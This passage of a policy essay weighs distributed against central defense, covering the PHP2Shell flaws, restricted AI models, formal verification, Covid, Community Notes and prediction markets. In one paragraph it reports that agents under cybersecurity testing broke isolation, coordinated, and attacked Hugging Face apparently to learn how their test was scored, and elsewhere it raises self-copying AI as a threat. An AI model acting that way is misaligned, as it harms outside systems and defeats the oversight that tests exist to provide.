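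Some owners didn't know they had PHP because it came inside another product. Sanabria, a security practitioner, pointed out in late October that it runs in old home routers, storage devices and company equipment with a web page for settings. Their owners usually have to wait for the manufacturer to supply an update, which may never come for a 12-year-old router. Sanabria considered these devices low risk as long as they weren't exposed to untrusted networks.

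### The attacks that followed

Attempts to exploit the flaws were far more common than successes. By the morning of October 26, a Dutch research group had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers that he had made easy to attack. The security firm Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement that an attack on a European government agency involved the flaws.

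Evidence of victims emerged within days. On October 29, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign that had breached servers affiliated with the US government. The campaign used AI to help hit about two dozen targets, according to Jones (2026) in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*.

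The attackers took over firewalls, which organizations buy to protect their networks. The firewalls seem to have been running outdated software, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*. As of October 30, no site running WordPress, the popular publishing software built on PHP, was known to have been compromised. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reports that the flaws might affect more than 22.6 million exposed systems.

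The PHP flaws alone didn't give the attackers full control of the firewalls, so they needed another flaw in a different part of the system. This offers some support for Buterin's preference for software with isolated parts. Isolation forced the attackers to do more work, but it didn't stop them, because they had that other flaw.

In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the alarm had been excessive. Quick patching probably prevented some attacks, especially at the large hosts. But it can't be the main reason so few victims are known, because many servers stayed unpatched and most of those seem to have survived too. Whittaker and Sanabria both thought defenders had been lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit. Break-ins can go undetected for months, so the number of known victims may rise.

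The luck depended partly on restraint by Calif and Trail of Bits, the security firm that took second place in DARPA's contest. Both had working attacks and kept them private. Trail of Bits's chief executive called its version "production-grade" and said it worked against ordinary servers under normal conditions. As far as Sanabria could tell, most of the attacks that other people had published didn't work. For at least a few days, website owners were relying on private experts they hadn't chosen and mostly hadn't heard of.

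In November, another PHP flaw reopened a similar path for attackers (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). Operators who had just finished one emergency update had to start another. The ratings agency Moody's had found that companies typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already using, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. If AI keeps finding serious flaws faster than that, many operators will never catch up.

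### Who gets the strongest models

AI companies have responded by giving selected defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to partners in its Project Glasswing program, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. According to Constantin, OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized access to its own program, Daybreak, for defenders with few resources.

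A head start is useful only if it is long enough for people to install the patches as well as write them. The PHP flaws took about two months to go from discovery to a released patch. If installation takes another three, defenders need about five months. Suppose attackers get an equally good model six months after the selected defenders do. A flaw that defenders find on the first day will be patched a month before then, but one they find three months in will remain open on many systems for two months after attackers get the model.

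This is a good reason to restrict a model briefly when its skills are new, but the restriction can't replace faster installation. If automatic updates cut those three months to one week, then by the time attackers had the same tools, defenders could have dealt with most of what they found in the first three and a half months.

Buterin would emphasize the political drawbacks of restriction. A hospital that defends itself with a restricted model depends on the company to keep offering it at a price the hospital can afford. The company also chooses who counts as a defender. Large firms with security departments are easy to recognize, but a volunteer in another country who maintains an obscure but essential component may look no different from a criminal. A government could also pressure the company to withdraw the model.

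The PHP discovery weakens the case for restriction in another way, because Calif used models that anyone could buy. Restricting the best model wouldn't have kept these flaws from a skilled attacker. Restriction might matter more against unskilled attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that if people could adapt the best models for hacking, the barrier to entry "may decrease sharply".

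A company that keeps its strongest model from outsiders can also be the source of an attack. In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

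Limits on who may use OpenAI's models would not have prevented this incident, because no criminal had to steal a model to cause it. Hugging Face needed secure systems of its own, whether or not it trusted OpenAI. The incident is strong evidence for Buterin's view that defenses should work even when the most powerful organizations make mistakes. But it doesn't show that wider access would have been safer. If agents can do this by accident while a leading laboratory is testing them, people who downloaded similar agents could use them to do the same on purpose.

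Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A small defender can keep using the model even if its maker goes bankrupt or changes its policy, and can use it to examine private code without sending that code to another company. An attacker gets the same benefits, and nobody can monitor the attacker's use or cut it off.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a compromise with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on October 23, 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before publishing the weights in November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

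The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general skill at programming and planning, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Someone with the weights could also train the model further on the missing material. The removal may hinder a defender testing their own website as much as it hinders an attacker. The approach seems worth using because it makes misuse a little harder with little apparent downside, but an 81% success rate is too high to treat the model as harmless.

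### Proving that code is correct

All of this assumes that software will keep having flaws. Buterin hopes AI can help people write software without them. In February 2024 he said he was excited about using AI for formal verification and finding bugs, because bugs in code were probably Ethereum's biggest technical risk.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. A proof about a payment program covers every possible payment, while testing covers only the payments someone tries. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

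This is nearly ideal for Buterin's purposes, because an unknown programmer or an untrustworthy AI could write the code and its proof, and anyone could check the result on their own computer. A proof also helps defenders without giving attackers a list of flaws, so it meets the 2021 request for clearly defensive techniques better than a tool that searches for flaws does.

There is good evidence that formal verification works. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues used automatically generated programs to test compilers, the tools that turn source code into something a computer can run. They reported more than 325 bugs across the compilers they tested. One of the compilers, CompCert, had a formally verified core. After about six years of computing time, they had found no case in which that core produced incorrect code.

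The traditional obstacle is the labor. In 2009 researchers finished verifying seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, with a proof that took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, a program of a million lines would need about 2,300 person-years. AI can now write computer-checked proofs of difficult mathematics, so this obstacle is shrinking quickly, and Buterin's hope is much more realistic than it was in 2009.

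Deciding what to prove is the harder problem. Suppose the specification for a payment program is that no account may go below zero. A program that refuses every payment meets it. The specification also has to cover which payments should succeed, who may authorize them, and what happens if the power fails halfway through. If it omits a requirement, a program can be proved correct and still be unsafe. AI can help draft a specification, but someone who understands the software's purpose has to judge whether it is right.

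A proof also depends on assumptions about everything around the program. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* and found 16 bugs. Sources of the bugs included incomplete specifications, the verification tools, and mistaken assumptions about the surrounding software. The verified parts behaved as proved, but users also depended on the rest of the system.

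Verification could have helped with PHP. Both flaws were mistakes in how the language handles memory, according to Constantin, and a proof can rule out all such mistakes. Many newer programming languages can also rule them out, with much less effort. But someone would have to rewrite or verify decades of code without breaking the websites that depend on its quirks, and every operator would then have to install the result. People still running an unsupported version in October would have been no safer.

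### How the evidence divides

Distributed defense has its best record in finding flaws. Two teams found the PHP flaws separately, and DARPA got good results from competing teams whose tools are now public. If one agency had controlled all the search tools, a single wrong judgment like the one in 2024 could have left the flaws in place for longer. Central funding still helped a great deal. OpenAI paid for Calif's audit, and the US government paid for DARPA's contest.

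Preparing and releasing a patch requires a central group, but it can be small and needs no power to compel anyone. PHP's was almost too small. The PHP Foundation's director told Reuters that the foundation had one full-time staff member. According to Whittaker, bug reports were rising while the number of contributors stayed about the same, and large technology companies weren't paying their share. Stronger institutions would have helped, but the maintainers mostly needed money and staff, and giving a minister a forecast wouldn't have produced the patch any sooner.

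The evidence on installing patches favors central help, perhaps more than Buterin would. The large hosts could protect many customers at once, while individual operators struggled to find out whether they were affected. The US government ordered federal agencies to install the patches by October 29, Greig reports, but nobody could give that order to the rest of the web. Protecting a shared network often depends on its weakest member, so better tools for skilled volunteers leave much of this problem unsolved.

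Neither side has a decisive case on access to strong models. A short head start for defenders looks sensible, but a permanent monopoly would leave everyone exposed to the mistakes of a few companies, and the Hugging Face attack showed that such mistakes happen. A reasonable compromise would be to restrict new hacking skills for a limited time, include small maintainers among the first users, and spend that time getting patches installed. Getting patches installed may need the most money. For example, a school whose website still runs PHP 7 needs someone to spend a week moving it to a supported version, not a model that can find more flaws.

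## Pandemics and public information: experts at the center or tools for everyone

Everyone involved in the PHP emergency could agree that the flaws were real and that the patch fixed them. Early in the Covid pandemic, by contrast, people disagreed about how the virus spread, and the World Health Organization (WHO), which many governments looked to for an answer, gave the wrong one. Buterin's main evidence against central authorities comes from the pandemic. In *d/acc* he writes that research funded by several major governments may have caused it, and that the WHO failed for years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne. He adds that forced distancing and vaccine mandates led to a political backlash that may last for decades.

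### Covid as evidence against the center

The claim about airborne spread is the best supported. On March 28, 2020, the WHO announced on social media that Covid was "NOT airborne". In July, 239 scientists backed an appeal by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*. The WHO accepted in April 2021 that people could catch the virus from air that lingers in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but it didn't call the virus "airborne" until that December, according to Dyani Lewis in *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (2022). So it took about 13 months to correct the substance of its announcement and 21 months to correct the wording. That is a little less than the "years" claimed, but it was long enough to do harm, as many shops put up plastic screens and many families disinfected their groceries when they should have been opening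 windows.

Other central bodies did better. In March 2020 Japan's government was already telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact, because its advisers suspected the virus spread through shared air. The WHO's mistake is therefore a stronger argument against relying on one global authority than against relying on governments. People who distrusted the authorities made mistakes too. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that US pharmacies filled more than 88,000 ivermectin prescriptions in one week of August 2021, about 24 times the usual number. Large trials later found the drug did little or nothing for Covid.

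The origin of the virus is still disputed. In June 2025, the WHO's advisory group on origins said that most of the available evidence pointed to a spillover from animals, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because China hadn't shared the information it had asked for. In January 2025, the CIA had said with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely. Buterin's "may have been" is fair, and the missing information supports his point that authorities can hide their own failures. But a laboratory leak wouldn't clearly favor decentralization, because private and amateur laboratories can have accidents too, and spreading the work among more of them would create more places where one could happen.

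The evidence on mandates is mixed. In *COVID-19 vaccination mandates and vaccine uptake* (2022), Alexander Karaivanov and colleagues studied rules requiring proof of vaccination to enter places such as restaurants. In Canadian provinces, weekly first doses rose by more than 60% after governments announced the rules. The researchers estimated that by the end of October 2021 the rules had raised the share of eligible people with a first dose by 8 percentage points in France and 12 in Italy.

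Stephen Rains and Adam Richards (2024) compared US states that imposed vaccine mandates with states that banned vaccine requirements. They found no effect on initial Covid vaccination, but lower uptake of Covid boosters and flu vaccines in the states with mandates. States differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that mandates caused the lower uptake. The two studies are still consistent with each other, since a mandate may get people vaccinated this autumn but make some of them less willing next year. A study that stops after three months would measure only the benefit.

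### What central bodies did well

The strongest evidence for putting experts at the center is the COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorized a vaccine that December. Manufacturers normally wait for trial results before they build large production lines, because most candidates fail. Governments reduced that risk for manufacturers by committing money early. The US program, Operation Warp Speed, backed six candidates and agreed in July 2020 to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized them.

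If each of six candidates had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. A vaccine is a best-shot good, so one success was enough, but only a very rich buyer could afford the likely failures.

Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on a model of what would have happened without vaccines, but it would still be large after any plausible correction, and nothing volunteers did in the pandemic prevented nearly as many deaths.

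Countries that depend on central institutions elsewhere may have to wait for help, however. Rich countries bought far more than their share of the early vaccine doses. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each had reached the 20% coverage target set by COVAX, the international purchasing program.

Corbevax is the best argument for vaccine designs that anyone is free to use. A team in Texas led by Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi developed the vaccine and didn't patent it. The Indian company Biological E manufactured it, and India's government ordered 300 million doses while trials were still under way. Even with a free design, a government still had to promise to buy the vaccine before it could reach many people.

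Buterin accepts much of this. He regards the vaccine programs as a huge success and complains that they stalled afterwards. He also thinks many of the measures he wants would need at most about $5 billion of government money and no coercion. He objects mainly to compulsion. In *My techno-optimism* he hopes for a world that doesn't need "the sledgehammer of social compulsion" because buildings, tests and locally made vaccines already provide most of the protection.

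### A pandemic in 2042

Buterin describes such a world in a short story in *d/acc*. In 2042 a new virus appears, and prediction markets give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Wastewater monitoring and public social-media data had helped people stop the previous two outbreaks early. A day after scientists identify the virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it from one breath or after 15 minutes in a room. Within weeks, any modern medical facility should be able to make a vaccine from public instructions. Someone with an immune condition uses an AI assistant on their own device to find restaurants with clean air. The assistant relies on readings that thousands of people share in a form that protects their privacy.

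Most people take no action at first, because air filters already protect them. Later, 60% follow a basic protocol of masks and home isolation. Two months after the first reports, the outbreak is over, and nobody has ordered a lockdown.

Whether this would work depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Buterin's only figure here is the 60% who comply. Suppose that one case would normally infect 3 others, that filtering halves this to 1.5, and that people who follow the protocol pass on 60% fewer infections. The reproduction number is then:

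3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96

The outbreak barely shrinks. The next table shows what happens if only compliance changes, starting from 1,000 new cases.

| Share who follow the protocol | Reproduction number | New cases ten rounds of infection later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1.14 | 3,707 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1,629 |
| 60% | 0.96 | 665 |
| 70% | 0.87 | 248 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 83 |

The tipping point is just under 56%. If one person in twenty stops following the protocol, the outbreak barely shrinks, and if one in ten does, it grows.

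A reproduction number slightly below 1 is also too high for Buterin's timetable. If each round of infection takes five days, two months is 12 rounds, and at 0.96 new cases fall only from 1,000 to about 610. Getting from 1,000 cases to one in that time would require a reproduction number of about 0.56. The locally made vaccine might account for the difference, but only if people accepted it quickly.

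Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. Masks also protect the people who wear them. If the protocol cuts a person's chance of catching the virus by 60% as well, the reproduction number falls to about 0.74.

Other assumptions are too optimistic. The calculation assumes that the 40% who ignore the protocol are spread evenly through the population. If they mostly meet one another, in the same workplaces and churches, the reproduction number within their group stays near 1.5 and the outbreak keeps growing there. A virus whose cases each infect 6 others would still have a reproduction number of 1.2 with filters everywhere and perfect compliance. Buterin has imagined a plague whose cases each infect 18 others. Its reproduction number under the same conditions would be 3.6, so stopping it would require much cleaner air.

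### Clean air, ultraviolet light and sewage

There is good evidence that filters remove viruses from the air, but less evidence that they prevent infections. Jenna Gettings and colleagues (2021) compared elementary schools in Georgia and found 39% fewer Covid cases in those that had improved ventilation and 48% fewer in those that had also filtered the air. If these figures applied to all transmission, a 39% reduction would leave the reproduction number in the 2042 example at 1.17, and a 48% reduction would leave it at almost exactly 1. But schools that improved their air probably took other precautions too, and children also catch viruses at home.

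Julii Brainard and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies of air treatment in real buildings and found no strong evidence that it protected people. Many of the studies were small or measured germs in the air instead of illness, so the review mostly shows that researchers haven't run enough good trials. A good trial is expensive because it has to follow many buildings through at least one winter, and companies have less reason to fund one because nobody can patent fresh air.

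Far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of around 222 nanometers, could do more. It kills microbes but barely penetrates the outer layers of skin, so lamps can stay on while people are in the room. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that the lamps cut the airborne level by more than 98%. That was equivalent to replacing the room's air 184 times an hour, while even hospital rooms usually get only 6 to 12 air changes. The lamps produce some ozone, so rooms still need ventilation.

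Results from a test chamber may not hold in occupied buildings, however. Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested germicidal ultraviolet appliances in four Australian care homes and found no clear difference in respiratory infections in their main comparison, though a secondary analysis found about 12% fewer. Residents could still infect one another in rooms without the appliances. Filters and lamps seem well worth installing, since they work against many viruses and require almost no effort from the people they protect. But the evidence does not yet show that they would halve transmission across a whole city.

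Distributed defense had one clear success in the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 the engineer Richard Corsi and the filter manufacturer Jim Rosenthal designed an air cleaner that people could make by taping four or five filters to a household fan. Parents and teachers built many of them for their own classrooms, without waiting for the WHO to change its position on airborne transmission. Tests at the University of California, Davis showed that the device cleaned air for about a tenth of the cost of a commercial purifier.

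Wastewater monitoring needs even less from the public. People shed many viruses before they see a doctor, so a laboratory that samples a city's sewage can notice an outbreak early. Jordan Peccia and colleagues (2020) found that virus levels in New Haven's sewage rose one to four days before hospital admissions and six to eight days before officials reported positive tests. In San Diego, Smruthi Karthikeyan and colleagues (2022) detected new variants up to 14 days before patient testing did. Most monitoring looks for known viruses, though, and finding an unknown one requires much more expensive sequencing.

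Early warning also needs someone to respond. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone was known to be paralyzed, and the health service offered a booster to every child in the city aged one to nine. A network of hobbyists might have found the virus, but it couldn't have provided the boosters.

Buterin says his work on clean air is inspired by the engineers who defeated cholera in the nineteenth century. In London those engineers worked for a central body, the Metropolitan Board of Works, which dug up streets across the city to build sewers. The last big cholera outbreak, in 1866, struck a part of the East End that the new system didn't yet serve. Clean water protected Londoners every day without requiring their trust or cooperation, as Buterin wants, but it took a powerful authority to provide it. Clean air may need one too, since a family can buy its own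 filter but can't replace the ventilation in its child's school.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

In the 2042 scenario, people also have to trust the air tester. Better judgment among leaders, the aim of the 2021 agenda, doesn't determine what the public believes. Buterin would rather give everyone tools for judging claims than have an authority decide what is true. His favorite example of this info defense is Community Notes, where volunteers propose and rate the notes that appear under misleading posts on X. The program's builders told Asterisk, in *The Making of Community Notes*, that Covid was a good test case because it was so polarizing.

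A simple majority vote would let the larger political side decide. Community Notes instead tries to work out how much of a note's support comes from its quality and how much from its politics. As *Community Notes by X* explains, the algorithm counts "not helpful" as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1. It then models each rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

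The overall mean is the same for every rating. The rater intercept is high for people who like most notes. The factors represent viewpoints, so their product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note intercept is the approval left after the other terms account for as much as they can, and it serves as the note's helpfulness score.

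The algorithm estimates a factor for every rater and every note without any labels for who is on the left or the right. It adjusts these factors until its predictions match the real ratings as closely as possible. People who tend to like the same notes end up with similar factors, which correlate closely with political ideology.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, left-leaning raters have a factor of −1, and right-leaning raters have a factor of +1. A note needs a score of about 0.4 to appear.

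| Note | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Note factor | Helpfulness score | Shown? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | No |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 | No |

For note A, the model predicts 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for the left and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for the right. Viewpoint explains the ratings completely, so the score is zero. It would still be zero if 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people had rated the note, even though 80% of raters would have found it helpful.

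The real algorithm also pulls scores toward zero when there are few ratings, so three friends can't get a note displayed just by rating it highly. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that in practice a note needs at least 10 ratings.

Note C is the difficult case. It might be entirely accurate and still stay hidden because one side dislikes its facts. The algorithm measures agreement, which is often a good sign of accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings and compared the results across 13 countries. They conclude that the system's design causes it to do too little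 about polarizing posts.

### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The notes that do appear are usually right. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024), who judged 97% of the notes they examined about Covid and vaccines entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues also cite research showing that after a note appeared on a misleading post, reposts fell by 46% and the post's author became more likely to delete it.

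A note can only affect what happens after it appears, though. According to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, half of the notes that received a verdict in the seven months to March 2026 took more than about six hours to get it, and a tenth took nearly two days. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reviews research that found notes often miss a post's most viral phase. If 800 of a post's 1,000 expected reposts happen before the note appears, a 46% drop in the remaining 200 prevents 92 reposts, or about 9% of the total.

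Most proposed notes never appear. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that on 91% of posts for which someone proposed a note, no note ever earned helpful status. Some of those posts probably didn't need a note, but others did. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, looked for false claims about the US midterm elections on X and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). NewsGuard made its own list of false claims, so it acted as the kind of judge that Community Notes tries to do without. But one of the claims was that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification, and anyone can check that no such law exists.

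Displayed notes can also disappear, because people keep rating them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their helpful status. Some of these reversals may be corrections, but the paper identifies polarized rating as a weakness. Organized groups can exploit this weakness. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that a group of users coordinated during Britain's 2024 election to remove notes from Conservative Party accounts. The effort seems to have affected 84 posts.

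In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), 5 to 20% of raters acting in bad faith were enough to make the algorithm useless, depending on how polarized the other raters were. Coordinated raters could suppress the notes they targeted with almost no effect on others, which would make the attack hard to notice. Real attackers would have to guess how X detects them, so they may need a larger share of raters than in the simulations.

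### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI systems that propose notes, which human volunteers still rate. By September 2026, the number of notes displayed each day had risen by 86%, according to Miller and colleagues. In June, only AI had proposed notes for 42% of the posts that displayed one, so many of those posts might otherwise have had no note.

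People seem to like these notes. R Street, an American think tank, found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and found the opposite. X displayed 13.07% of its notes and 18.02% of human notes on the same posts. This was partly because X let AI systems see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so most human notes came first and collected more ratings.

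When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings instead, the AI notes did better. Centrist raters scored them about 0.10 higher on a 0-to-1 scale, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters thought the AI notes used more neutral language and cited better sources. In R Street's data, raters' most common complaint was that an AI note wasn't needed, for example because the post was a joke.

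AI writers have also made the program less distributed. Indicator reported that eight of them wrote 50.3% of all notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, one system, the Community Writer, wrote 52%. SpaceXAI, which owns X, runs the Community Writer using its own Grok models.

SpaceXAI has limited its own influence in several ways. The Community Writer uses the same public connection as its competitors, its code is open source, and volunteers' ratings determine which notes appear. A government fact-checking office would rarely offer as many protections. But SpaceXAI trained its writer to produce notes that raters will approve, and the system deletes a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts the note will fail. Early deletion saves the volunteers time, but it could also remove accurate, unwelcome notes before anyone has a chance to change their mind.

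### Betting on what will happen

Prediction markets, which Buterin also recommends, deal with claims about the future. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% can expect to make 20 cents per contract by buying, and their buying pushes the price up. People therefore have a reason to reveal what they know.

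Prediction markets have forecast disease on a small scale. Philip Polgreen and colleagues (2007) gave health workers in Iowa money to trade on how much flu there would be, and found that the prices predicted it two to four weeks ahead. A nurse who had seen an unusual number of sick children could add that information to the price by trading, without writing a report.

Buterin names low volume as a major practical flaw of prediction markets, because few people trade on anything but the most prominent events. The economist Robin Hanson designed a partial solution, an automatic trader that always offers to buy and sell. Raising its price from *p* to *q* costs *b* × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)), where the market's sponsor chooses *b*. If *b* is $100, anyone can push the probability from 20% to 70% for $98. If *b* is $100,000, the same change costs about $98,000. In a market that opens at 50%, the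 sponsor can lose up to 0.69 × *b*, so a sponsor who wants to make the market harder to move must risk a larger loss. Buterin suggests using AI traders to increase volume, which would help if their trades reflect useful information and they don't all make the same mistakes.

A busy prediction market is harder to manipulate than a thin one, because more traders are ready to profit by correcting a distorted price. In thin markets the correction can be slow. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed random bets in 817 markets. The effects on prices faded but were still visible 60 days later, and markets with more traders and more volume recovered better. A local market on an outbreak would probably be very thin, which would make it easier for a government that wanted to hide the outbreak to manipulate the price.

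Prediction markets also need someone to decide what happened, and a dispute over a death toll would matter much more than the one in 2025 over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. People traded more than $200 million on the betting site Polymarket on whether he would wear one before July of that year. Many news outlets said he had worn one in June, but the holders of a cryptocurrency token, who settle the site's disputes, ruled that he hadn't.

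Prediction market prices for pandemics are also hard to act on, because they already reflect how traders expect people to respond. Suppose a market shows a 60% chance of a large outbreak, people put on masks, and the price falls to 20%. Anyone who concludes that masks are unnecessary has misread the price, which is low only because traders expect people to keep wearing them. A good adviser could explain this to a minister, but the public would need an explanation too.

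### Who runs the tools, and who believes the experts

Community Notes has no central judge of truth, but Elon Musk's company owns it and can change the algorithm, restrict the data or close the program. Volunteers couldn't move the notes to another site where readers would see them next to the posts. Musk says that the notes can correct anyone, including him. NewsGuard found at least four false election claims on his account, none with a note, but so few posts by anyone get notes that this isn't evidence of special treatment. Buterin has suggested building something similar into web browsers to cover the whole internet, which would at least weaken any one platform's control.

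The program also relies on experts more than it seems to. R Street found that AI writers often cited Reuters, the BBC and professional fact-checkers, and that notes disputing factual claims cited US statistical agencies more than 3,500 times. If those institutions shrank, volunteers and AI systems would have less to cite. Meta, which owns Facebook, ended its American fact-checking program in 2025 and adopted its own version of Community Notes. It is now testing notes as a replacement for fact-checking in 16 Latin American countries, though its Oversight Board has objected that they aren't an adequate substitute.

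The central model has a similar weakness, because leaders depend on people who may not believe them. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) compared Covid infection rates across 177 countries and found that trust explained more of the differences than standard scores of pandemic preparedness, which explained little. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13% of infections, and doing the same for people's trust in one another would have prevented about 40%. Trusting countries differ in other ways, so these estimates are rough guides at best.

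In the 2042 example, a fall in compliance from 60% to 50% turned a shrinking outbreak into a growing one. A minister with an excellent forecasting system could know this and still be unable to prevent it. The Pew Research Center found that the share of US adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist, said as she left the job in 2022 that the organization should have called the COVID-19 virus airborne much earlier.

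## When distributed defense may be too slow: surveillance, pauses and a trusted leader

The WHO's mistake about airborne Covid did a lot of harm, but people eventually corrected it. Website owners who installed the PHP patches too late could usually rebuild a hacked site from a backup. Distributed defense does well against threats like these because thousands of separate defenders can try different things and copy what works. It may do badly against a threat that needs to succeed only once, such as an engineered virus that kills most of the people it infects, or an AI system that copies itself to other computers faster than anyone can shut it down.

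The most serious objection to d/acc is that such a threat may arrive before the defenses are ready. The short end of the range Buterin once gave for very powerful AI, five to 500 years, now looks much more likely. AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, as Buterin points out in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), and some people now expect AI that could destroy the world in less than three years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks AI systems capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year, though they also might not. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored that post, but Decker says the views are independent.)

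Even three years is short for many of Buterin's defenses. If building owners improve ventilation only when the old system wears out, after about 20 years, about 15% of buildings will have better air three years from now. Defenders also tend to start late. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an essay marking a year since the book of the same name, notes that Anthropic had stumbled on Mythos's hacking ability by March but announced Project Glasswing, its program for defenders, only in April. Defenders still got a head start, but only because one company had the model and chose to withhold it.

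### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom set out the general problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or gray, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will keep inventing things, and they can't uninvent what they have invented.
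2. There may be a black ball in the urn.
3. The world is in what Bostrom calls a "semi-anarchic default condition". Police can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Countries can't reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.
4. If technological development continues, people will therefore at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves this condition.

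He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's best-known example is an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. Real nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce. Before physicists worked this out, they had no guarantee that a bomb would be hard to make. If anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and a battery, cities might not have survived. He describes four ways in which a technology could be this dangerous.

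| Kind of danger | Example | How it leads to devastation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone can make at home | A tiny minority use it |
| A safe first strike | A weapon that destroys an enemy's power to retaliate | Great powers attack because they fear being second |
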